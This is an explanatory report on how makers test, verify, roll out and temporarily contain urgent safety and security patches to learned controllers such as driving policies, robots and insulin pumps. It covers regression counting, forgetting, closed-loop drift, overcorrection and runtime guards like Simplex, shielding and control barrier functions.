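# Testing Standards for Rapid Safety Patches to Learned Control Systems

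## Learned controllers and the steps of an urgent fix

A learned controller is a trained model, often a neural network, whose outputs act on a physical system such as a car, a drone, an insulin pump or a power plant. Engineers train it rather than writing its behaviour down as rules. They choose a model, supply data or a simulator, define a numerical measure of good behaviour, and let an optimisation program adjust the model's parameters to improve that measure. When someone finds a dangerous fault in a controller already in use, the maker has to change the controller, usually in a hurry. A safety patch is a change to a deployed controller that removes a hazard or a security weakness. A hotfix is a patch released outside the maker's normal schedule.

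Each day spent preparing a patch leaves a known hazard in place, but releasing it with too little checking may add a hazard that nobody knows about yet.

### A car-following controller

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance behind the one ahead, is a convenient example because a very small version needs only two inputs, the gap and the speed at which it is closing, to output an acceleration. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) trained controllers of this kind in simulation and then studied how to repair them. Each controller chooses an acceleration every 0.1 seconds and holds it until the next choice.

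The policy is the rule, stored in the trained parameters, that maps the controller's observations to its actions. In *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation*, Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2025) write it as π_θ: S → A, where S is the set of physical states, A the set of actions and θ the parameters. Retraining changes θ but not the car, the road or the other drivers.

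Physics supplies the next state. Let p be the gap, v the relative speed (negative while the cars approach each other), a the relative acceleration (positive when the rear car brakes) and Δt the time step. Then:

- new gap = p + v·Δt + ½·a·Δt²
- new relative speed = v + a·Δt

Both numbers go straight back into the policy. In this arrangement, called a closed loop, each action changes the state the controller receives next. A small error at one step therefore changes every later input, sometimes leading to situations that were rare in training.

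The loop also separates a mistake from its consequence. While the gap is closing, full braking prevents a collision only if p is greater than v²/(2·a_max), where a_max is the hardest available braking. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² and is closing at 20 m/s needs 25 metres. At 20 metres it has hit nothing, yet no remaining action will save it, and the error to correct lies some steps back. (Kresse and colleagues allowed their simulated car 100 m/s², roughly ten times what real tyres can deliver, so the distances in their experiment are much shorter. The reasoning is the same.)

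Ordinary training did not prevent collisions even in this toy problem. Kresse and colleagues trained five controllers by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, and ran each one 1,000 times. The controllers collided in 12% to 33% of their runs.

A controller also has an operating scope, meaning the roads, weather, speeds or other conditions in which its maker allows it to act. Vehicle standards use the term operational design domain for this. For a car follower, the scope might be dry motorways in daylight. The scope matters in an emergency because a maker can often narrow it long before repairing the policy.

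### How much of the system is learned

Most products contain more than a policy. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical cruise control system in which a neural network finds the vehicle ahead in camera or radar data and estimates its distance and relative speed. A conventional planner then computes candidate speed profiles, and a standard feedback formula turns the chosen profile into throttle or brake commands. Only the first stage is learned, but a bad distance estimate will lead to a wrong acceleration even when the other two stages work correctly.

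Larger driving systems traditionally follow the same modular plan, with separate parts for perceiving the scene, predicting what other road users will do, planning a path and executing it. Engineers may train some of these parts and program others. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) lists easier debugging and independent replacement of components among the advantages of this design, and both help when one component needs an urgent fix.

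The alternative is end-to-end training, in which, according to *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026), one model maps raw sensor inputs directly to driving actions. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) reports training a steering policy for openpilot, a commercial driver-assistance product, without any hand-engineered behaviours. However, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the label "end-to-end" "increasingly overloaded", since many systems described this way keep recognisable internal stages and train them towards a common driving goal.

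Mixed designs are common. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapts openpilot to follow a route through junctions. The network proposes the path, and a few lines of ordinary code set the speed as the lowest of three limits: the target speed, the speed the bend allows, and the speed the vehicle ahead allows. When the team switched off the third limit, at-fault front collisions rose from 15 to 76 in 433 test scenes. Most of the protection against hitting the vehicle ahead therefore came from a readable rule, but that rule relied on a learned estimate of the vehicle's position.

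Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, also argues for a mixture. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), its head of onboard software says that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Waymo has a commercial interest in that view, and its own system is heavily learned. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) explains that the company's driver, simulator and the critic that evaluates the driving all draw on one foundation model. A reviewer of a patch to such a system would want to know whether the tools that test it could share its blind spots.

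### Editing a line and retraining a policy

Suppose the speed rule above mistakenly took the highest of the three limits. An engineer would find the line and correct it. Such edits do go wrong, but a colleague could read the change and trace which other functions depend on it.

To make a learned policy brake earlier behind motorcycles, engineers add examples or penalties that describe the behaviour, and the optimiser then changes a great many parameters at once, because no single line of the policy holds that instruction. Gao and colleagues retrained about 5% of their model, roughly 19 million of its 385 million parameters. The final training took one hour on a single graphics processor and moved the trained weights by 3.9% from the shipped ones. The number of test scenes with a score of zero (for a collision, leaving the road or leaving the route) fell from 247 to about 35. They were aiming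 for a new ability, not an urgent repair, but a safety patch by retraining works in the same way, and the figures suggest that computing time need not delay it.

Finding out what else has changed is harder. Even when part of a network is frozen, its output can change if the layers that feed it are retrained. Gao and colleagues froze the weights that produce the estimate of the vehicle ahead because the speed rule depends on that estimate. But those weights take input from layers that the team was retraining, so the estimate could still have drifted. The team therefore added a training penalty to hold it to the shipped model's values.

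Kresse and colleagues measured how widely such changes spread in the car-following problem. Three methods of retraining altered the controller's output in about 41%, 48% and 97% of states. Their own method, which attaches a local correction, altered 8% or 13%, depending on whether they specified in advance which states make a collision unavoidable. These percentages count differences as small as a millionth, so 97% does not mean the car drives completely differently. The average change under the three retraining methods ranged from 0.04 to 0.32 on a control scale from −1 to 1. A reviewer also cannot tell from the percentage which of the altered states matter.

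A regression occurs when a controller fails, after a change, in a situation it previously handled correctly. Lu and colleagues give the example of a care robot that can reach its patient from everywhere except the kitchen. After the repair, it can reach the patient from the kitchen but drives unsafely in the patient's bedroom. Ordinary code has regressions too, but in a policy one set of parameters produces all the behaviours, so retraining to fix the kitchen can change how the robot drives in the bedroom, and the retraining gives no sign that the engineer should check there.

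### Safety fixes and security fixes

A safety fix corrects errors that a controller makes without outside interference. For example, the car follower might brake late behind motorcycles because its training data included few of them. Security fixes address ways a person could make the controller err or break the software around it. Zhou and colleagues showed, using software from a production cruise control, that tampering with camera images can cause forward collisions. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports that adversarial patterns designed for physical placement in a scene raised the share of one planner's plans with an unsafe time to collision from 4.9% to 22.8% on a driving benchmark.

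The distinction does not determine what kind of repair the maker needs. Fixing a hole in the update software requires editing code, while a planner that a printed pattern can mislead may need retraining or an added guard.

The possibility of an attack affects how quickly a fix is needed. Ordinary traffic triggers a safety fault at some rate, and next week's rate will probably be similar to this week's. An attacker triggers the fault on purpose, chooses when to do it, and may be able to repeat it on every vehicle that runs the same software. Releasing the fix can also reveal the weakness, because anyone who compares the old and new versions can see what the maker changed. Vehicles still waiting for the update are then at greater risk than before.

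Regulators of ordinary computer systems have shortened their deadlines for this reason. In June 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, issued a directive to federal agencies and warned that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and exploitation of the flaw it fixes. HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* gives the shortest deadline as three days. CyberScoop reported that at one large agency only 1% of the vulnerabilities belonged in the three-day window, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

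The evidence on how quickly attackers exploit vulnerabilities is less uniform than the warnings. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates a mean time to exploitation of minus seven days, which means that attacks often begin before a patch exists. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that among vulnerabilities with known attacks, the share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 28.93% in 2025 to 23.43% in the first half of 2026. Both findings can be true if attackers exploit a minority of flaws long before anyone else learns of them. Both figures concern general computing, so neither sets a deadline for patching a car or an insulin pump, but they make it unwise to assume that a weakness is safe because the manufacturer has not announced it.

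Security fixes also take longer to finish. Zhou and colleagues point out that an intruder with access to the driving software could alter the update settings and block later patches. CISA's directive requires agencies, in certain cases, to check whether an attacker got in before the patch arrived.

### From detection to closure

An urgent fix passes through nine steps. Titles differ between makers, and in a small company one person may hold several of these roles.

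| Step | Decision | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Is this a fault in the controller or an isolated event? | Engineers who monitor the fleet, or the security team |
| Assess | How severe and how frequent is it, and does it justify a hotfix? | A safety committee, advised by engineers |
| Restrict | Should the operating scope shrink, or an older version return, in the meantime? | The safety committee with the operations staff; sometimes a regulator |
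| Repair | Change the code, retrain the policy, or add a guard? | The engineering lead |
| Test | Has the fault gone, and has anything else broken? | A test team, preferably separate from the patch's developers |
| Verify | Which safety properties need proof, and over which states? | Safety engineers, with an outside assessor where rules require one |
| Release in stages | Which units get the patch first, and what must hold before more do? | A release manager, under conditions set by the safety committee |
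| Watch | Do field results match the tests, or should the rollout stop? | Operations staff with authority to halt it |
| Close or reopen | Has the hazard actually gone? | The maker's senior safety board; a regulator can reopen the case |

Testing and verification are separate steps because a test runs the controller only from sampled starting points, while verification tries to prove something about every starting point in a defined set. In a second simulated task, steering a car around obstacles, Kresse and colleagues saw no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 sampled runs, but their verification procedure flagged a possible violation after three time steps. This may have been a rare failure that sampling missed, or an artefact of the procedure's deliberately cautious approximations. They could not tell which, but repaired it anyway.

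Waymo's account of a 2025 fault involving school buses, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, shows how one company divides the decisions. Engineers identified the behaviour and developed the change, a Field Safety Committee chose on 30 October to send it out as a hotfix, and a Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, when every affected car already had the new software. A recall here is a formal declaration of a safety defect and need not involve taking any car to a workshop. The decision to recall can come months after the fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes an earlier case in which improved software had reached the whole fleet by 26 December 2024 and the board decided on the recall in May 2025. The regulator can also review a fix after the maker has deployed it. Coglianese (2026), in *US opens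 probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, reported that NHTSA had begun to examine whether the school-bus fix had worked.

The steps of an urgent fix affect the balance between the harm from a late patch and the harm from a hasty one. If the known fault does harm at a rate h per day and further testing would take T days, waiting allows h·T of harm. If the patch has a probability p of carrying a new fault, which would do harm at a rate g per day for the D days until someone noticed and stopped it, the expected harm from the patch is p·g·D. The extra testing is worth the delay only if it lowers p·g·D by more than h·T. Restricting the controller lowers h, which allows more time to test. Releasing in stages lowers g, because fewer units carry the new fault, and close watching shortens D. For a security weakness, h may jump on the day the details become public, and a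 plan based on the earlier value will then allow too much time. The maker can get some estimate of h from incident reports, but it can estimate p and g only from testing and verification, and a hotfix leaves less time for both.

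## How a fix breaks behaviour that worked before

A patch can remove the fault it targets and still make the controller more dangerous in other situations. This can happen in at least five ways. Retraining can shift outputs in situations nobody meant to change. A small shift can grow as the controller runs. A fault in another component can start to affect behaviour. The controller can overreact to the hazard it has learned to avoid. Training against corrupted inputs can make it worse on clean ones. Researchers have measured some of these effects in controllers, but the evidence for others comes mainly from image classifiers and language models, or from reasoning alone.

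### Counting what a patch broke

A negative flip is a test case that the old version passed and the new version fails. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), a study of image classifiers, defined the negative flip rate as the fraction of all test cases that are negative flips.

Suppose a maker runs 10,000 scenarios. The old version fails 200 of them and the patched version fails 120.

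| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passed | 9,760 | 40 | 9,800 |
| Old version failed | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Total | 9,880 | 120 | 10,000 |

The patch fixed 120 scenarios and broke 40, so the negative flip rate is 40/10,000, or 0.4%. The overall failure rate fell from 2.0% to 1.2%, but a third of the remaining failures are in scenarios where the old version was safe.

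The average doesn't show how many scenarios a patch broke, because it changes only with the difference between the number fixed and the number broken. If 200 scenarios failed before a patch that fixes 120 of them and breaks 40 others, 120 fail afterwards. A patch that fixed 80 and broke none would also leave 120 failures, as would one that fixed all 200 and broke 120 others. The average also gives every scenario equal weight, however often it occurs. If each fixed scenario occurs once per million kilometres and each broken one occurs ten times, the first patch removes 120 failures per million kilometres and adds 400.

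Some flips appear even without any intended change. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting values. Both reached 78.3% accuracy but differed on 10.4% of the images, which implies a negative flip rate of about 5.2% if one replaced the other.

Some newer work uses a different denominator. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the number of cases the old version passed. In the example above, that gives 40/9,800, which is almost the same rate, but the two rates differ more when the old version fails often. Anyone comparing published rates should check which denominator each one uses.

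Sheng and Lu also found that flips in language models are not confined to the questions the old model found hardest, and that the link between difficulty and flips weakens as the tasks get harder. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) makes a similar point about classifiers, whose predictions can flip after a slight shift in the decision boundary even when they were confident and correct. If controllers behave the same way, retesting only the cases the old version barely passed would miss many regressions. This is an inference, because the models studied answer separate questions rather than control a system.

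Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence of flips in driving. In *ContinualDrive*, they updated two learned planners, networks that turn the positions of surrounding road users into a path for the car. They trained on one group of scenarios at a time, then reran the other groups in simulation. In their main set of runs, updating the planner called PlanTF changed the pass-or-fail result in 26–29% of scenarios outside the group just trained on, but the net share of passes fell by only 0.6 to 6 percentage points. Across all 12 PlanTF runs, earlier groups lost 116 passes and gained 117, so an average would have shown almost no change.

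Some of this churn comes from randomness in training rather than the content of the updates. Two runs that differed only in their random seed disagreed on 4 to 13 of 56 scenarios. A maker who wants to know what the new training data did therefore needs a second run for comparison. The cause matters less when deciding whether to release a particular version, because that version still fails scenarios that the previous one passed.

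### One set of parameters for every situation

Suppose a simple car-following controller brakes in proportion to closing speed divided by gap, and one adjustable number, k, sets how hard. Raising k by 20% to protect motorcyclists makes the car brake 20% harder behind lorries too. A neural network has enough parameters to treat the two differently, but it will learn to do so only if something in the training requires it.

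An update moves the parameters from θ to θ + Δ. For a small update, the output in some other state s changes by roughly ∇π(s)·Δ, where ∇π(s) lists how sensitive that output is to each parameter. The change is zero only if the sensitivities and the update happen to cancel. The retraining examples determine Δ, so s does not affect it unless the engineers include s, or a similar state, in the training.

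In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied agents that play Atari video games. In one agent, a single update computed from 32 recorded moves changed the preferred action in about 9% of states. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states, the median guess was 1,000. This churn dropped sharply when they replaced the deep network with a linear function, which suggests that the network is largely responsible. A changed button press in a game is often harmless, so these figures show how widely an update changes behaviour but don't measure the damage.

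Catastrophic forgetting occurs when learning something new destroys much of what a model could do before. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured it on real robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. When a separate model was trained for each of five single-arm tasks, the average score was 86.9 out of 100. One model trained on the same tasks in sequence averaged 31.4 at the end, scoring 85 on the last task and 20, 0, 20 and 32 on the four before it. Mixing stored examples of the old tasks into the training prevented the loss.

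*Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (Garg, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports that success on ten earlier simulated tasks fell from 90.8% to 16.6% after fine-tuning on new ones. On a real robot, a general model fine-tuned with demonstrations of picking up objects became better at grasping, but it would reach for a green cube when the instruction named the purple one, an error that a test of grasping alone would have missed.

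Other researchers find much less forgetting. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) concludes that strong pretraining and a small amount of stored data may be enough to limit it. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, held forgetting below about 2% in simulation without storing any old data. Zhu and colleagues object that simulated benchmarks underestimate the problem, because the tasks are too alike and may overlap with the pretraining data.

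That objection may be right, but the training method seems to explain more of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues combined a large pretrained model, reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, and low-rank updates, which restrict how each layer's weights can change. When they replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which imitates recorded demonstrations, forgetting rose from 0.3 to 78.7 points. Zhu and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning and recorded a loss of 81 points on their real single-arm tasks. Without low-rank updates, forgetting in the simulated tasks was 40.9 points.

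According to Hu and colleagues, reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts changes the policy gradually because it can only make actions the model already tries more or less likely. Demonstrations can force the policy towards actions it almost never took. Model size also matters because, near a solution to the old tasks, an update Δ raises their loss by about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F measures how sensitive those tasks are to each parameter. In a large network, changing the parameters in most directions barely affects the old tasks. The average sensitivity along the new task's updates was 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for a policy with 12 million parameters. Many controllers in drones or medical devices are even smaller, so the reassuring results for large models may not carry over to them.

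All of these robots were learning new tasks, which is a bigger change than most safety patches. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) reports the experiment closest to an urgent repair. The original driving policy was safe in 1,464 of 1,708 simulated scenarios. Guan and Li retrained all its parameters by reinforcement learning on scenarios in which it drove unsafely. The retrained policy drove safely in 111 (45.5%) of the 244 scenarios that had been unsafe, but unsafely in 593 that had been safe, a negative flip rate of 35% across all 1,708. A correction that left the original parameters unchanged fixed 117 scenarios and broke 13. The retrained policy is a weak baseline, because a careful team would have included safe scenarios in the training, but a team in a hurry might well train only on the failures it has just collected.

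Some repairs may be impossible even with careful selection. Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, argue that a single controller of limited capacity may be unable to succeed from every starting state, because success from one can come at the expense of success from another.

Training fewer parameters is not a reliable safeguard either. Li and colleagues updated a second planner, Diffusion Planner, with the usual shortcut of training small added modules, which changed just 0.61% of its parameters. In one run, its driving score fell from 0.823 to 0.318, and it failed 28 of the 48 scenarios it had passed at the start. One group of training scenarios caused nearly all the damage, and when another group came next, training on it largely reversed the damage. The drop may be partly due to their training recipe, which left out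 the common step of averaging the weights over time.

### Small changes that grow in the loop

If a patch makes the car follower brake slightly earlier, the gap at the next step is a little larger, which changes the next action too. If each step multiplies the difference between the old and new runs by a factor L, an initial difference d becomes d·Lᵗ after t steps. Over five seconds at ten decisions a second, or 50 steps, a difference of one centimetre shrinks to 0.05 millimetres if L is 0.9 and grows to 1.2 metres if L is 1.1.

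A difference of 1.2 metres may determine whether a driver in the next lane pulls into the gap. The patched car is then in a situation that the old version never reached in the same test and that the patch's developers may not have simulated, so the old version's safety record is of little use there. The factor L also depends on the policy, so a patch can both introduce the first difference and change how fast differences grow.

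In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied controllers that learn by imitating an expert's recorded runs. They proved that, for some problems, any smooth, deterministic imitator makes larger errors in operation than on the recordings, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even in a physical system that damps disturbances by itself. The recordings are consistent with two different systems, and a policy that imitates the expert well enough will destabilise one of them.

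This is a worst-case result about imitation, so it does not show that every patch drifts. The same paper proves that sufficiently varied expert data avoids the problem, and its simulations suggest that committing to several actions at a time helps. But a hotfix trained on a few similar recordings of one incident lacks varied data, so low error on those recordings is weak evidence that it will drive safely.

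Li and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in driving planners. They measured how far each planned path lay from the recorded path, without letting the plan move the car. By that measure, PlanTF improved on its original version in 6 of 12 runs, but its score fell in all 12 when it controlled a simulated car. Conversely, one update made the planned paths worse by 1.56 metres on average, yet in scenarios outside the group it had just learned, the simulated car still passed every one it had passed before, plus 13 more. Two likely reasons for the mismatch are drift and the distance measure itself, which counts a harmless metre on an empty road the same as a metre towards a pedestrian, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

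### Faults that another component kept hidden

Suppose a detector reports vehicles only within 60 metres. The planner that uses its output has a bug that makes it read a missing speed estimate as zero beyond 80 metres. Nobody notices, because the planner never receives such an input. Then a patch extends the detector's range to 120 metres so that the car can react sooner to motorcycles. The detector passes its tests and the planner is unchanged, but the car now brakes on clear motorways for distant traffic that it treats as stationary.

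Errors can also cancel out. If a detector reports every gap as 3 metres shorter than it is, engineers may tune the planner until the car keeps a comfortable distance. Correcting the detector then makes the car follow 3 metres closer.

These examples are hypothetical, but the school-bus fault in Waymo's cars, covered in a later section, is a case of interaction on public roads. An unchanged policy can also fail when something around it changes, as Garg and colleagues found when they moved the head camera of a simulated robot. Success on its ten familiar tasks fell from 90.8% to 51.6%. The new view was different rather than better, but a better camera in a different position could have the same effect.

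Changing how a network's output is converted into motor commands can also break old behaviour. Many robot policies output numbers on a standard scale, which ordinary code turns into physical commands using the range of movements in the training data. If new data doubles that range and the code recalculates the scale, an output that used to move a joint by 5 degrees now moves it by 10. Zhu and colleagues found that the choice of scaling method significantly affected how well their robots retained old tasks.

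In each of these cases, the changed component would pass a test on its own. Counting the detector's negative flips would not help, since all its answers could be right. Testers have to count negative flips in the output of the whole system running together.

### Overcorrection

Engineers often discourage hazardous behaviour by adding a penalty to the training reward. Suppose driving on earns 1 point, stopping earns 0, and a collision subtracts λ points. If the controller estimates the chance of a collision at q, the expected reward for driving on is 1 − λq, so it stops whenever q exceeds 1/λ. With λ = 100, it stops when the estimated risk is above 1%. If the engineers raise λ to 1,000 after a crash, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and the controller also stops at risks between 0.1% and 1%, where it previously drove on.

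A plastic bag on the road might have an estimated risk of 0.5%. The old version drove on, which would be safe 199 times in 200 if the estimate is right. The new version stops every time, even if a lorry is close behind. The engineers meant the penalty to prevent one kind of crash, but it applies wherever the estimated risk falls between the two thresholds. Training doesn't teach the controller to avoid causing rear-end collisions and blocked junctions unless the reward also counts them.

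Braking harder can be less safe, even in response to the hazard the patch targets. In one scenario Guan and Li examined, the car slows for a red light while another vehicle enters from the side. The original policy brakes harder and the two vehicles collide. The repaired policy speeds up from 7.3 to 8.2 metres per second and passes safely. A patch that penalised speed near side traffic would have made this case worse.

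Their fully retrained policy also shows how hard it is to predict the side effects of a safety objective. The objective was to reduce unsafe behaviour, but in the scenarios that had been safe, the policy's efficiency score rose while its scores for risk, comfort and compliance with traffic rules fell. Its behaviour in those scenarios was closer to haste than to the excessive caution one might expect. This result doesn't establish how often a penalty produces a car that stalls or swerves.

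Whether a test detects a stalled car depends on what counts as a pass. Li and colleagues required a planner to make a minimum amount of progress and avoid at-fault collisions, so one that stopped and stayed there would fail. The same planner might get a perfect score in a test that counted only collisions.

In the same study, the training group that badly damaged Diffusion Planner is labelled "stationary". The damage is well documented, but the label does not show that the planner overcorrected by learning to stand still. The group labels are historical, and in five of the seven groups fewer than 5% of the training samples are of the named type.

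### Training against disturbed and hostile inputs

Ordinary training minimises the average error on the recorded inputs. For each input s, robust training searches for the disturbance δ, within some limit ε, that causes the largest error, and minimises the error on s + δ. A maker might use it after discovering that dirt on a sensor or an attacker's printed pattern can mislead the controller.

The car follower shows why this can worsen ordinary performance. It is closing at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s². If the distance reading may be wrong by up to 5 metres in either direction, a reading of 30 metres means the true gap is between 25 and 35 metres. Avoiding a collision takes full braking at 25 metres, but only 6.7 m/s² at 30 metres and 5.7 m/s² at 35 metres. The controller has only the reading, so to be safe in the worst case it must brake fully in all three cases. When the sensor is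 working perfectly, which may be almost always, the car brakes harder than it needs to.

A larger ε makes more states indistinguishable and increases the performance lost to robustness. If all the states that could produce a reading require the same action, robustness need not reduce performance in principle. A second, independent sensor can also reduce the loss by narrowing the range of gaps that fit the readings.

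This argument shows the direction of the trade-off but not its size in a trained policy. Losses in classifier accuracy would be a poor estimate of that size, because the error from a slightly worse action may be harmless in one closed loop and grow in another. The maker has to measure it by running both versions on the same undisturbed scenarios and counting the negative flips, which are scenarios the old version passes and the new one fails.

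A patch for an ordinary fault could also make a controller easier to attack, for instance by making it rely more heavily on a visual cue that is easy to fake. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes "robustness negative flips" in classifiers, where the old model withstood an attack and the updated one does not. The risk to controllers is inferred from these results, but checking for it is straightforward. The maker repeats the comparison on disturbed inputs, using new attacks designed against the updated policy because the old attacks exploited weaknesses in the old one.

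## Reducing the danger before the fix is ready

Checking a patch for regressions takes time, and the faulty controller stays in use meanwhile. An interim measure is a restriction, rollback or added guard that lowers the danger while the maker prepares the patch. A maker has roughly five choices in the first hours, and how quickly it can carry out each one depends mostly on what its engineers built before the fault appeared. The times below are rough estimates.

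| Measure | Time to take effect | What must already exist | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop operation | Seconds to hours | A command that reaches every unit, and a safe state to stop in | Units stop where they cause a hazard, or people lose something they depend on |
| Narrow the operating scope | Minutes to hours | Limits that the maker can change as data, and a signal for when they apply | The signal comes late or misses the hazard |
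| Roll back | Minutes for connected units, longer for others | An earlier version that still works with current hardware and data | An old fault or security hole returns |
| Hand over to a simpler controller | Seconds | A checked, up-to-date backup on board | The backup takes over in a state it cannot recover from |
| Add a runtime guard | Seconds if already installed, often weeks if not | A model of the physics, reliable measurements and a safe fallback action | The model is wrong, or the guard intervenes too often |

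### Stopping

Stopping a robotaxi reduces the danger only if it stops somewhere safe, such as its depot, because a car that halts on an expressway can cause a crash. On 31 March 2026, cars from Apollo Go, the Chinese company Baidu's robotaxi service, began stopping in the middle of roads in Wuhan. A traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis suffer mass malfunction on Wuhan roads* (2026) reports that a suspected system failure had triggered safety stops. Some passengers were stuck on an expressway, others got out among moving traffic, and there were minor collisions, although police said nobody was hurt. Baidu had not chosen these stops as an interim measure, but a maker that ordered its whole fleet to stop at once could expect something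 similar unless the order also covered where to stop.

Waymo had to halt its San Francisco service in December 2025 when a power cut hit nearly a third of the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to depots in waves. But Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately.

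Some systems have no safe way to stop quickly. An aeroplane has to keep flying until it reaches somewhere to land. A person with type 1 diabetes whose pump stops delivering insulin can develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood, within hours. Disconnecting a large generator from a power grid cuts supply at once, so the grid's frequency falls and automatic protection may disconnect other equipment. Makers of these systems need a backup that keeps the process running.

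### Narrowing the scope and rolling back

Narrowing the operating scope keeps most of the service running. A drone operator can lower the permitted wind speed, and a pump maker can disable automatic correction doses while leaving background dosing on. In a recall over construction zones, Waymo restricted freeway driving before its fix was ready, according to NHTSA. The change is quick if the limits on roads, weather and speed are stored in a file that the maker can update remotely. If they are part of the trained policy, the maker has to retrain the policy, and the restriction takes as long as the repair.

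A rollback returns the units to an earlier version. It helps only if the fault was introduced after that version, and it undoes every other change made since. Suppose version 8 of a controller fixed a vulnerability in its remote-access software but also made it brake late. Returning to version 7 would correct the braking but bring back the vulnerability, which attackers may have learned about from the release of version 8. Many devices block the installation of older software for this reason.

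The maker can avoid reopening the security hole by restoring only the old policy and keeping the newer security software. But the old policy may then run with a newer detector or map that nobody has tested it with, and the combination can expose the kind of hidden fault described in the previous section. To keep a rollback ready for an emergency, the maker therefore needs to test the old policy regularly with the current versions of everything else.

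### Handing over to a simpler controller

The maker can leave a backup controller in charge until the patch is ready. The backup usually performs worse than the learned controller but is easier to check. For example, an insulin pump can return to a fixed background rate that a clinician set, and an aircraft can fly a holding pattern with a conventional autopilot.

Handing control to a backup has its own risks. If the learned controller has just given a large dose of insulin, a backup that delivers it at a fixed rate can push blood sugar too low. A rate set a year ago may also no longer suit the patient. For each backup, engineers have to work out the states from which it can keep the process safe, and make sure that the handover happens in one of those states.

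### Runtime guards

A runtime guard overrides the learned controller only when the controller is about to act unsafely. The oldest of the common designs, Simplex, consists of a high-performance controller, a checked backup and a rule for switching between them. Lui Sha and other researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed it in the 1990s, partly so that engineers could upgrade control software in a running system without fully trusting the new version.

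The rule has to account for what the car could do before the next check. The car follower from the first section makes a new decision every 0.1 seconds. Closing at 20 m/s, with brakes that can manage 8 m/s², it needs 25 metres to avoid a collision. If the guard took over only when the gap reached 25 metres, it could be too late, because the learned controller might accelerate before the next check. At 3 m/s², the car would use up about 2 metres in 0.1 seconds and would then need 25.8 metres to brake from its higher speed. The guard must therefore take over at about 27.8 metres.

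Shielding replaces the switching rule with a table of permitted actions. Engineers divide the possible states into cells, each covering, for example, a one-metre range of gaps and a one-metre-per-second range of speeds. A program starts with the set of all collision-free cells and removes any cell where no action is guaranteed to keep the system inside the set, whatever the other vehicles do. It repeats this until every remaining cell has at least one such action, and the table permits only those actions. While the car is driving, the shield either offers the policy only permitted actions or replaces a forbidden choice with a permitted one.

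The computation is practical for two inputs. Dividing the gap into 100 steps and the speed into 40 gives 4,000 cells. Six inputs with 100 steps each would give a trillion cells, so engineers have to simplify larger problems. The guarantee then holds only if the simplified version includes everything the real system can do.

Control barrier functions avoid the table by using a formula. Let p be the gap, c the closing speed and A the hardest available braking. Then

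B = p − c²/(2A)

is the distance left over if the car brakes fully from now on. The guard must keep B from falling below zero, and it does so by requiring, at every moment, that

rate of change of B ≥ −α·B

where α is a positive constant that the engineers choose. B may shrink, but the permitted rate falls towards zero as B does, so B never becomes negative. If the vehicle ahead holds its speed and the car brakes at a, then B changes at a rate of −c·(1 − a/A), and the inequality becomes

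a ≥ A·(1 − α·B/c)

With A = 8 m/s², c = 20 m/s and α = 0.5 per second, the guard requires the following.

| Gap (m) | Distance left over, B (m) | Minimum braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 40 | 0 |
| 45 | 20 | 4 |
| 35 | 10 | 6 |
| 25 | 0 | 8 |

If the policy commands 1 m/s² of braking at 45 metres, the guard raises it to 4 m/s², but it does not change a command of 5 m/s². Doubling α to 1 removes the requirement at 45 metres and lowers it to 4 m/s² at 35 metres. The guard therefore intervenes later, and the required braking then rises more steeply.

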